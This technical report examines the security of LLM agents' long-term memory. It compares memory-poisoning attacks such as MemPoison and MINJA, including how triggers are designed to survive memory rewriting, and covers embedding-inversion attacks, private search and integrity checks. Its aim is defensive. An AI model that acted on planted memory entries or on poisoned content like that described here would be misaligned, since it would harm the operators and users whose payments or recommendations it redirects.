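An operator should take the success rates for every stage of an attack from the same experiment. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four earlier attacks on four memory systems and found that the stages interfere with each other. Rewording the hostile text to make it easier to retrieve cut the writing rate from 59% to 47%, because the added words crowded out the message. The memory system's rewriting cut retrieval from 93% to 78%. Multiplying the best writing rate from one paper by the best retrieval rate from another may therefore give a rate that no actual attack achieves.

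All these rates also assume that the agent reads a hostile text. Suppose the purchasing agent reads two such texts in a year, and each has a 65% chance of causing a false payment. Without safeguards, the chance of at least one false payment is 88% (1 − 0.35²). If a second person must approve payments and catches 95% of the false ones, that chance falls to about 6%. In this example, the approval matters far more than the difference between any two models in the table, except where Sonnet's refusal to write to memory stops nearly all the attacks.

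### Memories that filter and rewrite what they store

Managed memory extracts and rewords facts instead of storing text verbatim, which might seem to offer some protection at the writing stage. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on memory systems that work this way. They gave a personal assistant 2,000 harmless memories, planted one false record through a conversation, and then asked questions containing a trigger, a phrase chosen in advance to bring up that record.

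Each cell of the table gives the shares of attempts in which the system stored the record, retrieved it as the top result, and followed it, so the last figure is the overall rate.

| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim storage | 100 / 83 / 72% | 100 / 45 / 45% | 100 / 100 / 99% |
| A-MEM | 87 / 54 / 31% | 72 / 30 / 26% | 100 / 93 / 89% |
| LangMem | 63 / 2 / 2% | 27 / 5 / 3% | 91 / 90 / 83% |
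| Mem0 | 57 / 3 / 2% | 17 / 14 / 3% | 98 / 98 / 95% |

Filtering nearly defeats two older attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA, on LangMem and Mem0. AgentPoison fails because the memory system drops its trigger as noise, stores it apart from the false claim, or rewords it. MINJA depends on long chains of reasoning, which the system shortens or breaks up. Wang and colleagues' attack, also called MemPoison, gets around this by joining the trigger and the claim in one coherent statement and making the trigger resemble a name, because rewriting tends to preserve names. It still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time when another model reworded every entry and question beforehand.

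These rates leave out the chance that the trigger appears in a later question. Wang and colleagues suggest an attacker could hide the trigger in a document the agent reads later, or choose a phrase the victim tends to use. Both seem feasible, but each adds a condition the attack has to meet.

For comparison, the researchers planted false statements without a trigger. The memory systems stored these in 87% to 100% of attempts but never retrieved one as the top result. This is the clearest case of a high writing rate with no effect, but it doesn't show that the purchasing agent is safe. The planted statements were unrelated to the test questions, whereas a false note about a supplier's account shares its subject with every question about paying that supplier.

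Two teams measured very different success rates for MINJA on the Mem0 memory system. Zang and colleagues adapted the attack for delivery through a web page or document, and it succeeded 40% to 53% of the time, depending on the agent software. Wang and colleagues measured 3%. The teams used different models and questions. Zang and colleagues' agents also received the top five records, while Wang and colleagues scored retrieval on only the top one. An operator therefore can't assume that a published success rate for MINJA on Mem0 applies to another configuration.

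A cautious model seems to protect an operator mainly when it controls what goes into the memory, so an operator who hands that job to a provider's model may give up much of the protection. In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues attacked Hermes, where the same model writes the memories and answers from them. With Claude Opus 4.6, the attack succeeded only 12% of the time, mostly because the model declined to store the false entry. When a separate system wrote the memories and Opus only answered from them, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Similarly, in *Hidden in Memory*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely wrote a false memory about an action, but when Pulipaka and colleagues put such memories into its store themselves, it acted on them in 60% of related tasks.

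### Whether a full memory dilutes a false entry

Many experiments start with an empty or small memory store, while an agent that has worked for a year has thousands of genuine records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) raises this objection to MINJA, using agents that help clinicians query patient records. It argues that MINJA's high success rates may not hold in deployed systems, which accumulate many legitimate queries, retrieve varying numbers of memories and serve different kinds of users.

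The objection is partly right. Yang and colleagues tested it by filling the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, roughly 500 messages, before the agent began its tasks. All five memory systems then retrieved the hostile passage less often, and the agent acted on it less often. Letta had been among the most vulnerable, but its retrieval rate fell from 56% of later tasks to 8%, and the agent no longer acted on the passage. With the other four systems, the agent acted on it in 1.5% to 5.3% of later tasks.

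An attack that rarely succeeds on any one task can still have a high chance of succeeding at least once, because the false entry can affect every later task. With Memora, the most affected system in this test, the agent followed the passage in 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of the runs, which averaged about 22 tasks each. If the purchasing agent handles hundreds of invoices, the operator should care more about the 45%, since a single payment to the wrong account may be enough for the attack to succeed.

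In other experiments, harmless memories did much less to dilute the effect of false ones. Zang and colleagues loaded each store with 1,000 harmless memories, including ones with the correct answers to the test questions. An attack they tuned jointly for all three stages still succeeded 73% of the time, whereas agents without a planted memory produced the attacker's result 0.35% of the time. In *MemPoison*, the false record came first in over 95% of searches even among 7,000 harmless ones.

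The difference probably comes from the later requests. Yang and colleagues averaged over tasks from four areas of work. Many of these tasks were unrelated to the attacker's goal, and on those, harmless memories easily outrank a hostile passage. Zang and colleagues asked about the subject the attacker had chosen, and Wang and colleagues included the trigger in every question. As with planted documents, a genuine record helps only if it closely matches the same question.

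A false entry does not necessarily fade with time. Wang and colleagues planted a false record, then ran up to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue while the memory system merged, updated or forgot entries. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time. A memory system can also copy the error. If the agent pays the false account once and saves a note about the completed payment, its memory then holds two records in favour of that account. In *MemoryDojo*, about 40% of the tasks in which A-MEM returned hostile content involved a record written after the original one, even before Yang and colleagues tuned the hostile passage. An operator who finds and deletes the first note may therefore leave others behind.

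### Use outside the laboratory

The attacks work on commercial products. Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 of them by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant stored the false memory in 24 cases. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded in their main experiment, which is why Claude's rate was much higher here than in that experiment. The result shows that production systems don't block such attacks, but it can't be used to estimate how often a new one would succeed.

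There is less evidence about who uses the method. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a report on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, in which someone plants a recommendation in an assistant's memory so that the assistant later favours a product or company. Dash and colleagues list the report among real-world incidents, along with work by security researchers on Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock. A researcher's report on a product shows that an attack is possible there, which is weaker evidence than an attacker profiting from it. None of this shows how often agents encounter such texts, so the operator has to guess the frequency or measure it in its own incoming mail.

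The experiments also support treating planted recommendations as a risk. Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to get into memory. Once stored, false preferences for a product or brand influenced an average of 42% of the assistants' answers across related and unrelated conversations. A seller who plants a false preference takes much less risk than a thief who redirects a payment, and the victim may never notice. The purchasing agent's memory, for example, could contain a preference for one brand of bearings that nobody at the company ever expressed. Requiring approval for changed bank details would not catch this, because every payment would go to the correct account for a supplier the agent should not have favoured.

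## Limiting what the provider and other users can learn

A competitor could profit from the purchasing agent's memory without planting anything in it, just by reading the prices that the company negotiated. Reading the memory also helps a fraudster write a more effective forgery to plant there, because it reveals which supplier the company will pay next and how the agent words its questions.

The provider of an ordinary search index receives every record's text, embedding and tags. It also receives each question and knows which records it returned and when. The times alone can reveal which days a company pays its suppliers.

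Two other companies may see as much as the memory provider. If the operator uses a hosted embedding model, the company running it receives every record and question in plain text before the memory provider gets anything. If the language model is hosted too, its provider receives every record the agent retrieves. Encrypting the memory doesn't hide this text from either company, so the operator has to run the models itself or trust the companies that do.

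Other users of the agent normally see only its answers. An intruder who copies the provider's index may get the embeddings without the text.

### How an attacker turns embeddings back into text

An operator that keeps text on its own systems and sends the provider only embeddings can still expose the text. An embedding is a list of numbers that must preserve what the text is about for search to work. An attacker can use this information to reconstruct the text, which is called embedding inversion.

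The best-known method, vec2text, dates from 2023. Earlier attacks tried to produce the text in one step, and vec2text improved on them by correcting its guess repeatedly, as *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a study that set out to reproduce the results, explains. The attacker needs the stolen embedding e and access to the embedding model φ that produced it. A first network turns e into a rough guess x₀. The attacker then embeds the guess and passes the result to a second network, C, which writes a better one:

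xₜ₊₁ = C(e, φ(xₜ), e − φ(xₜ), xₜ)

The difference e − φ(xₜ) gives the direction of the guess's error, which the network uses to correct the guess. The attacker repeats this until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to e. In its strongest setting, the 2023 attack exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens (word pieces) long.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same attack against two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a note with a supplier's bank details. With at most five corrections, the attack recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions from OpenAI's embeddings word for word, ignoring capital letters. For Mistral's, the rates were 18.5% and 31.6%. The health texts may have been easier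 to recover because they use repetitive phrasing, such as questions that begin by asking for symptoms. An agent's notes about its suppliers are probably repetitive too.

These rates are lower than the 92% from 2023, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and a less resource-intensive version of the attack. They warn against reading their results as a repeat of the earlier experiment. Many of the inexact reconstructions were also close to the original in meaning. Training against OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five workstation graphics cards, and the attacker can then use the trained networks on any embedding from that model.

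The study did not separately measure how often the attack recovers names or numbers. This gap is important for the purchasing agent because an attacker might learn that the company buys bearings from a certain supplier and recently changed its account, yet get the account number wrong.

Keeping the name of the embedding model secret also gives little protection. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that an attacker can extract information from embeddings without knowing or being able to query the model that made them. Their method, vec2vec, relies on the observation that different models arrange the same meanings in similar shapes. It uses two unrelated collections of texts to train a translator from the unknown model's embeddings to those of a model the attacker has. Training rewards the translator for making translated embeddings indistinguishable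 from genuine ones, recovering the original embedding after translating there and back, and preserving the distances between embeddings. The attacker then runs an inversion method on the translated embeddings.

Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. For the best pairs of models, the reconstructed text revealed some information about 80% of the emails, as judged by GPT-4o. That is a low bar, and the reconstructions were rough. One preserved the recipient's first name and the fact that the email was about trades, but not the date. Translation also worked less well on specialised text. When the researchers translated 8,192 medical records between models built on different base models, the closest match was correct for 1% to 60% of the records, depending on the pair.

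The attack needs many embeddings. In one test, translation was nearly as accurate with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model as with a million, but it almost completely failed with 10,000. The purchasing agent has 1,048,576 embeddings, so somebody who steals them all has more than enough.

An attacker may be able to identify the embedding model anyway. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes how an ordinary user of a search service can do this by sending it questions and comparing the returned documents with those each candidate model would return. Odd inputs such as "Short answer only" help distinguish the candidates. The method assumes the attacker has the same documents as the service, so it would work better on a public supplier directory than on a company's private memory. Once the attacker knows the model, newer attacks don't require training a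 network against it. ZSInvert (2025) and Zero2Text (2026) have a language model propose texts, then embed those texts and use the results to guide further proposals.

Some defences add random noise to embeddings before storing them. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack on this defence. The attack trains one network to remove the noise, which requires only noisy embeddings, and then another to turn the cleaned embeddings into text. Noise also makes search less accurate, so an operator cannot simply add more until inversion fails. It is safer to treat an embedding like the text it encodes, with the same access rules and encryption.

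### What other users can learn from the answers

Suppose the company lets suppliers ask the purchasing agent about their invoices, and one asks what the company usually pays for bearings. The search finds a rival supplier's contract because its text is similar to the question, and the agent's software adds the contract to the model's input. Even if the operator has told the model to keep prices confidential, the supplier can rephrase the question until the model reveals something. Getting records through an agent's answers in this way is called extraction.

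Sometimes an attacker only needs to know that a record exists. Mu and colleagues describe membership inference, in which an attacker uses features of the answers, such as their confidence level, to work out whether a certain text is in the collection. For example, a supplier might ask about a contract with a particular rival and see whether the answer becomes more specific.

The result of one such test is rarely certain, but it can change the odds considerably. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 10% chance that the contract exists. The agent gives a specific answer 80% of the time if it does and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After one specific answer, the chance is

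0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%

A second specific answer to an independent question would raise it to about 97%.

The most reliable remedy for both attacks is to keep the model from receiving any record that the person asking is not allowed to see. The operator's software should identify the supplier from its login and restrict the search to that supplier's records. The restriction must not depend on anything the supplier types or on the model's judgement. Filtering the model's answers is weaker, because the model can paraphrase a price or confirm a guess without repeating any text from the contract.

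A filter that restricts what each user can retrieve still relies on the provider's software, which can fail as ChatGPT's did in 2023. Giving each group of users a separate index reduces the risk from filter errors, although a fault in the provider's account system could still mix up the indexes. Encryption under different keys offers more protection, as long as the provider doesn't have the keys.

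### Encryption depends on who has the key

Encryption turns a record into data that nobody can read without a key. Most providers encrypt the records they store, which is called encryption at rest. If the provider has the key, this protects the records from someone who steals a disk or a backup, but not from the provider or an intruder who takes over the running service, because the service decrypts the records whenever it searches them. Encryption at rest would have made no difference in the ChatGPT case, because the software would have decrypted the conversation before showing it to the wrong person.

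Some providers support "customer-managed keys", which let the operator manage the encryption key in a separate key service. The operator can then see when the memory service uses the key and can withdraw permission, which makes the stored records unreadable. But until the operator does so, the provider's software can still read the records. An operator considering such a service should therefore ask whether it ever handles the decrypted text.

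The strongest protection is to encrypt each record before sending it and never give the provider the key. The provider can then store and return records, but it can't rank them by meaning or rewrite them, so managed memory won't work. Some tasks don't require the provider to read the records. The purchasing agent already has the supplier's name when it pays an invoice, so it could file each supplier's bank details under a label computed from that name and a secret key. The provider would receive a meaningless label and return an encrypted record.

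The provider would still see when and how often the agent requests each label (the access pattern). *Compass* (Zhu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of attacks that reconstruct a significant part of the data or the questions from such patterns.

Searching encrypted records by meaning is harder. One approach encrypts embeddings so that the provider can still compare their distances. Search is about as fast as usual, but the provider learns which records resemble each other and which ones each query accesses. Tiptoe and Compass offer stronger guarantees and address different parts of the problem.

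### Tiptoe: hiding the question from the owner of the collection

Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues built Tiptoe, a web search engine whose servers learn nothing about the user's question (*Private Web Search with Tiptoe*). The internet technology blog Educated Guesswork introduces it as a challenge to the assumption that a search engine has to see a question to answer it. Tiptoe suits a case like the supplier directory, where the provider owns the collection and can read it, and the operator wants to hide what it is looking for.

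Tiptoe uses linearly homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add encrypted numbers together and multiply them by unencrypted numbers, without decrypting anything. These operations are enough to rank records by their similarity to a question, because the similarity is a sum of products, each of which multiplies an encrypted number from the question by an unencrypted number from the record.

The search works as follows:

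1. The provider sorts its records into groups of similar meaning and publishes the centre of each group.
2. The agent's software computes the question's embedding on its own machine and picks the group whose centre is closest.
3. It writes a long list with the question's embedding in the position of that group and zeros everywhere else, encrypts the list and sends it.
4. The server multiplies the encrypted list by the embeddings of all its records, and returns the encrypted results.
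5. The agent's software decrypts them and has a similarity score for every record in the chosen group.

Suppose the embeddings have two entries each, there are three groups, and the question (3, 1) belongs to the second. The list is (0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0). The server takes one record from each group, for example (5, 2), (4, 1) and (0, 7), and joins them into the row (5, 2, 4, 1, 0, 7). The dot product of the row and the list is 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13, which is the score of the record from the second group. The other records have no effect because they are multiplied by zeros. The server can't see the zeros and does the same work for every group, so it learns neither the question nor its group.

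The encryption is easiest to follow as an equation. Let x be the long list, A a public table of random numbers, s the agent's secret key, e some small random errors and Δ a large fixed number. The agent's software sends

b = A·s + e + Δ·x

with all arithmetic done on remainders after division by a fixed number. Without s, nobody knows an efficient way to tell b from random numbers. If D is the server's table of embeddings, the server computes

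D·b = (D·A)·s + D·e + Δ·(D·x)

The agent's software has s, so it can remove the first term. It then divides by Δ and rounds to remove the small errors, which leaves the scores, D·x. The product D·A takes the most computation and does not depend on the question, so the server can compute it in advance.

The agent has now identified the best-matching record, but requesting it by number would reveal the subject of the search. Tiptoe therefore fetches the result by private information retrieval, a method of getting an item from a server without revealing which one. This method uses the same multiplication, but with a list that has a 1 at the position of the wanted item and zeros elsewhere. Tiptoe retrieves web addresses this way. If the agent then opened the page normally, the website's operator would still see the visit, so a private supplier directory would have to deliver the whole entry by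 private information retrieval.

Tiptoe searched about 360 million web pages in 2.7 seconds on 45 servers, with 56.9 MiB of traffic per search. Roughly three quarters of that traffic can occur before the user has a query. *PIR 3*, Stanford lecture slides on the method, also lists about 300 MiB of storage on the user's side.

Tiptoe's results are less accurate than those of an ordinary search. On a standard benchmark, the best match appeared in position 7.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for a good search without privacy and 6.7 for a classic keyword method. Part of the reason is that Tiptoe searches only one group of records. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) explains that this type of search can't find a closer record in a group it didn't select. Tiptoe also does better on general topics than on exact strings, which is a drawback for an agent that looks up suppliers by name.

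Hiding the question from the provider does not make the answer trustworthy. Avramov and colleagues point out that private search systems usually assume that the server carries out the search faithfully. A dishonest directory could return false scores without knowing what the agent had asked. Proofs of correct search address this problem, but they usually require the provider to see the question.

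### Compass: hiding which records the agent reads

Compass is for data that belongs to the person searching, such as an agent's long-term memory. The operator encrypts the records and the search index and keeps the key, so the provider can store them without learning what they contain. Compass is also designed to hide from the provider which records and parts of the index each search reads.

The index is a graph in which each record is a node linked to records of similar meaning. The search starts at a fixed node, moves to the neighbour closest to the question, and repeats this until it can't get any closer. Most large search services use a graph like this, known as HNSW. If the provider ran the search, the route through the graph would show what the question was about, even if every node were encrypted. In Compass, the operator's software therefore runs the search and requests the nodes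 it needs.

To hide the route, it uses oblivious RAM, a way of reading and writing remote storage that makes every access look random. Compass builds on a version called Path ORAM. The provider's storage is arranged as a binary tree of buckets, and each bucket contains a fixed number of encrypted blocks, some of them dummies. The operator's software keeps a private list that assigns each node of the graph to a random path from the root of the tree to a leaf. To read a node, it does the following:

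1. It looks up the node's path and downloads every bucket along it.
2. It decrypts the blocks, takes out the node it wanted, and keeps the others in a small local buffer.
3. It assigns the node to a new random path.
4. It encrypts as many blocks from the buffer as will fit and writes them back along the old path.

If the agent reads the same record again, it downloads a different random path, so the provider can't tell that both requests were for the same record. Reads and writes also look the same to the provider, because each downloads a path and uploads it again.

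This secrecy multiplies the traffic. For the purchasing agent's 2²⁰ records, the tree might have 2²⁰ leaves and 21 buckets on each path. If each bucket contains four blocks, reading one node means downloading 84 blocks. An embedding with 1,024 entries takes up 4 KiB at four bytes per entry, so each read transfers about 336 KiB in each direction, not counting the links between nodes.

A graph search reads hundreds or thousands of nodes, and fetching them one at a time would require thousands of exchanges with the server. Zhu and colleagues reduced the number of exchanges to between 8 and 16 on average. Their software keeps a compressed sketch of the embeddings and uses it to fetch only the neighbours that lie in the direction of the question. In each exchange, it also fetches several nodes it is likely to need next, and it rearranges the steps of the oblivious RAM to shorten the wait. These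 changes made the search up to 125 times as fast as the simple version and about as accurate as an ordinary search.

Compass also detects changes to the stored data, because each bucket comes with a hash. The provider can still see when the agent makes a request, whether it is searching, adding or deleting, and roughly how much data the operator has. The agent could hide its timing by sending requests on a fixed schedule and adding dummy requests, but this would further increase traffic. Compass is designed for users who each search their own data, so it has no simple way to share one memory among several companies.

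A later system, Onyx, reduces exchanges with the server by running the operator's side of Compass inside a protected processor at the provider, so the operator has to trust that hardware.

### Faster search that leaks a limited amount

*MESS* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows some leakage in return for speed. As with Compass, the data belongs to the operator, who encrypts every record. The operator also gives the provider a short code of zeros and ones for each embedding, with similar codes for similar embeddings. Before sending a code, the operator's software flips some of the bits at random. The provider compares the noisy codes and returns a large set of encrypted candidates, which the operator's software decrypts and ranks properly.

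Noise in the codes can push the right record down the list. MESS therefore stores each record in 16 of 64 separate graphs, with different noise in each, so that the record has a good chance of ranking high in at least one. On one collection, storing each record in 16 graphs instead of one raised recall from 57% to 96%.

The privacy guarantee takes some care to interpret. Cui and colleagues prove that what the provider observes can favour one possible question over another by a factor of at most

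e^(η·D)

where D is the number of bits in which the two questions' codes differ, added up over all the graphs searched, and η depends on the noise and on how often the agent repeats the question. If the provider sees a question once and each bit has an 8% chance of being flipped, e^η is 0.92/0.08 = 11.5. For questions that differ in one bit, the provider can't be very sure which one it received. For questions that differ in ten, the limit is 11.5¹⁰, or about 40 billion, which is hardly a limit. The noise may blur the difference between two questions about the same supplier, but the provider could probably tell a question about bank details from one about office chairs.

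Adding more noise to the question would hide more of it but lower the search's recall. On a collection of 100 million embeddings, with 12,000 candidates per search, recall fell from 95.3% to 83.7% when the share of flipped bits in the question rose from 0% to 12%.

Cui and colleagues also compared MESS with Compass on the same collections. The figures below for both systems come from their test on TripClick, a collection of 1.5 million health texts, which is close in size to the purchasing agent's memory. The slow connection had a delay of 80 milliseconds per exchange, and the fast one 1 millisecond. The figures for Tiptoe come from its own test on 360 million pages.

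| | Tiptoe | Compass | MESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the collection | The provider | The operator only | The operator only, though the codes leak some meaning |
| What it hides about a search | The question and the result | The question, the result and which nodes it reads | Small differences between questions |
| Time per search | 2.7 s | 5.0 s slow, 0.34 s fast | 3.6 s slow, 0.02 s fast |
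| Traffic per search | 60 MB | 133 MB | 9 MB |
| Search quality | Clearly below ordinary search | About the same as ordinary search | Slightly below ordinary search |

MESS is 15 times as fast as Compass on the fast connection but only 1.4 times as fast on the slow one, where data transfer takes most of the time.

The same study tested a variant of Tiptoe on TripClick. Each search took about six minutes and 783 MB, whereas the original Tiptoe took 2.7 seconds on a collection over 200 times as large. The original ran on a cluster of servers and did much of its work in advance, which probably explains most of the gap. An operator considering such a service should ask for measurements of the actual product, because implementations of the same method can differ greatly in speed.

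Newer designs also combine the two ideas. According to Cui and colleagues, Pacmann keeps the collection with the provider, as Tiptoe does, but lets the user walk through a graph using private information retrieval. The search is therefore not restricted to a single group, though it still needs many exchanges with the server.

### Choosing for the purchasing agent

Compass offers the strongest protection of the three for the agent's own memory, but it transfers so much data that downloading the embeddings and searching them locally may be more practical. The embeddings of the 1.5 million TripClick texts take up 4.6 GB at four bytes per vector entry, and Compass transfers more than that after 35 searches. An agent that makes six searches per invoice over the slow connection waits 30 seconds and transfers 800 MB for each invoice.

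The purchasing agent's embeddings take up 4 GiB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary server. The company can therefore encrypt its records, store them with the provider as a backup, and keep a working copy and the index on its own machine. The provider then learns roughly how much data there is and when it changes. The company has to maintain a server instead of using a managed search service, but it avoids the specialized cryptography, and this seems the better choice for a million records. Compass makes more sense for a phone or any other device that can't store the whole index.

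If the company prefers to let the provider search, it can still keep the most sensitive fields out of the index. The searchable record might read "payment details for supplier 0417", while the account number and negotiated prices are stored in an encrypted field that only the agent's software can open. Inverting the embedding would then reveal only the description. The provider would still learn which supplier numbers come up and when.

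The supplier directory belongs to an outside provider, so the operator can't encrypt it, and questions sent to it would be hidden only if it used a design like Tiptoe. Without one, the company can ask to download the directory and search its own copy, which hides every question but requires regular updates. It can also request the entries for all bearing suppliers at once instead of just one, so that the provider learns which product is involved but not who will be paid. Otherwise, the company has to decide whether it minds the provider knowing whom it is about to pay. It probably won't mind for most suppliers, but it might during a confidential change of supplier.

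### Deleting records from a service

Suppose a sole trader asks the company to erase their bank details. The company can tell the provider to delete the record, and a later search will no longer return it, but this shows only that the record has left the search results.

Some indexes don't remove a deleted record immediately. MESS, for example, marks the record's nodes as inactive and leaves them out of future searches. Backups and summaries in managed memory may contain the record for longer. If a service erases the text but leaves its embedding in the index, an attacker could recover much of the text from the embedding.

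An operator that encrypts the records itself can delete them by destroying the key. This makes all encrypted copies unreadable, including those in backups the operator doesn't know about. To delete one supplier's records without losing the rest, the operator needs a separate key for each supplier. For 5,000 suppliers, 32-byte keys take up only 160 kB. But the operator has to keep track of every copy of each key, because a forgotten backup of a key would leave the records readable. Accidentally losing all copies of a key would also make that supplier's records permanently unreadable.

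Destroying the key makes only the copies encrypted under it unreadable. If the provider's software processed the decrypted text to search or summarise it, a readable copy may remain in a log, cache or export. The companies that run the embedding model and the language model may also have readable copies of any text they received.

No protocol can prove that a provider has erased every readable copy of a record. The provider can offer evidence of deletion, such as a signed confirmation or a scan of its disks, but it could produce the same evidence after copying the record to a machine that nobody inspects. Hashes and signatures can show that data exists and is unaltered, but not that there is no other copy. Audits can still increase the provider's risk of being caught keeping a copy, and contracts can impose financial penalties for doing so.

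The company should therefore be careful about what it tells the sole trader. If it encrypted the bank details before they left its machines, and no outside model ever read them, it can say that destroying the key has made the provider's copies unreadable. If the provider had access to the text, the company can say that it requested deletion and that the contract requires the provider to delete the data.

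## Checking that stored records come back unaltered and up to date

No protocol can prove that a provider has erased a record, but an operator can cheaply detect a changed one. The simplest check is a tag on each record. Before the purchasing agent sends a record to the provider, its software computes a keyed hash, which depends on a secret key as well as on the data:

tag = HMAC(k, label ‖ text)

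Before storing a record, the software uses a secret key to compute a tag from the record and a label stating what the record is (such as "bank details, supplier 0417"). HMAC is the standard way to compute this kind of keyed hash. When the record comes back, the software computes the tag again and compares the two. A provider that changes an account number in the record can't produce the matching tag without the key. The tag has to cover the label as well, or the provider could answer a request for one supplier's record with another supplier's, whose tag is also valid.

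According to AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, AgentCore Memory keeps outdated records and marks them invalid, but this history does not reveal whether someone changed a record outside the normal process. AWS therefore advises customers to add keyed hashes to sensitive records, using AWS's own key service. When one company holds both the records and the key, the hash protects against an intruder who reaches only the storage, but not against the company. Signatures have the same weakness. In an example from *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on open agent systems, the memory service itself signs a memory entry, so it could alter the entry and sign it again. The check covers the provider only if the operator keeps the key.

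Tags stop an attacker who writes directly into the database, but most of the attacks on long-term memory don't need that access. If an agent makes a note from a fraudster's email, for example, the note gets a valid tag like any other. AWS's further claim that checking records on reading catches poisoning attempts is therefore too strong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, overstates the protection even more by proposing signed embeddings "to eliminate" poisoning. Each signature would cover the hash of the text, its embedding, the time and the author. The survey is right to include the embedding, since a provider could otherwise leave a record's text intact and change its embedding so that no search finds it.

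Tags on single records also don't show that an answer is current. If the supplier changed banks in March, the provider can return February's record with the tag the agent computed in February. A version number in the tag helps only if the operator remembers the current number of every record. The provider can also claim to have no record for the supplier, which leaves the agent with no tag to check.

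### One hash for the whole memory

A Merkle tree solves both problems with a single stored hash. The operator's software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash is left, the root. For four records the tree is

h₁ = H(record 1), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

where each record includes its label. The operator keeps the root, and the provider stores everything else. To prove that record 3 is unaltered, the provider sends it together with h₄ and h₁₂. The agent's software hashes the record to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ and compares the result with its root. To pass off a different record, the provider would have to find two inputs with the same hash somewhere along this path.

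The purchasing agent has 2²⁰ records, so each record is 20 levels below the root. The provider sends one neighbouring hash per level, and at 32 bytes each, the proof takes 640 bytes. Doubling the number of records adds only one more hash, or 32 bytes.

When the supplier changes banks, the agent updates the tree as follows:

1. It requests the old record with its 20 neighbouring hashes and checks them against the root.
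2. It hashes the new record and combines it with the same 20 hashes, which gives a new root.
3. It sends the new record to the provider and replaces the old root with the new one.

The agent computes the new root itself, so it doesn't have to trust the provider for it. But it must not skip the first step. Otherwise, the provider could supply false neighbouring hashes, and the new root would commit the operator to altered records elsewhere in the tree.

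After the update, February's record no longer matches the root, so the agent rejects it. If the records are sorted by label, the tree can also expose a false claim that a record doesn't exist. To show that it has no record for supplier 0417, the provider must present the records for 0416 and 0418 and prove that they are next to each other in the tree. A search by meaning has no label to look up, so proving that the provider returned the right records takes other methods.

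Proofs for several records can share hashes. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 12 records in which seven together need four neighbouring hashes, the same number as one record needs alone. Ten results from the purchasing agent's memory would need at most 200 hashes, or 6.4 kB.

A single agent on an ordinary server doesn't strictly need the tree. The operator could keep the 32 MB of separate hashes, one per label, and detect the same alterations and old versions without any proofs. The tree is more useful when several agents share the memory, because each has to receive only 32 bytes after a change, or when the operator wants an auditor to check individual records without getting the whole list of hashes.

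### What such checks must cost

Manuel Blum and four colleagues first studied this problem in general in 1991. They defined a memory checker, a program that sits between a user and a large unreliable memory and has a small reliable memory of its own. For every request, it must either return the correct value or report a fault, with only a small chance of error. Its efficiency is measured by the size p of the reliable memory and the number q of accesses to the unreliable memory per request.

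Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, summarise the two constructions that Blum's group found for checking a memory of size n. One keeps only a cryptographic key in reliable memory and, like a Merkle tree, makes a number of accesses per request proportional to log n. It is secure if the adversary has limited computing power and some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other needs neither assumption, but its number of accesses per request grows with n/p, where p is the size of the checker's reliable memory. If that memory were a hundredth of the size of the data, the checker would make roughly a hundred accesses per request.

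For three decades nobody knew whether a cleverer checker could get by with a small, fixed number of accesses. Dwork, Naor and colleagues, in *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?*, ruled this out in 2009 for checkers that always access the same places for the same request. Boyle and colleagues extended the result to all checkers, including those that choose places at random or depending on what they have just read. They proved that

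p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q)

where O(q) stands for at most some constant times q. If p is much smaller than n, then q must grow at least in proportion to log n / log log n. With n = 2²⁰ and logarithms to base 2, that expression is 20/4.3, or about 4.6. The unknown constant means that this isn't an actual number of accesses, but it shows how little room there is below the tree's 20. The bound doesn't apply to an operator that keeps a hash of every record, because p then grows in proportion to n.

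An operator can trade the number of accesses per read against the number per write. In a design by Dwork and colleagues, a read takes about log_d n accesses and a write about d × log_d n, where the operator chooses d. With d = 32 and 2²⁰ records, that is about 4 for a read and 128 for a write, apart from constant factors. This would suit a memory that the agent reads far more often than it changes. Boyle and colleagues show that if each read took a fixed number of accesses regardless of n, writes would need far more accesses still. For checkers in general, it is an open question whether a fixed number per write would likewise force reads to need far more.

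The bound also limits how efficiently an operator can add integrity protection to systems that hide access patterns, such as the oblivious RAM in Compass. Boyle and colleagues conclude that no general method can protect every such system against a provider that tampers with the data without multiplying the overhead by another factor that grows as fast as log n, or nearly so. A method designed for one particular system can add less overhead.

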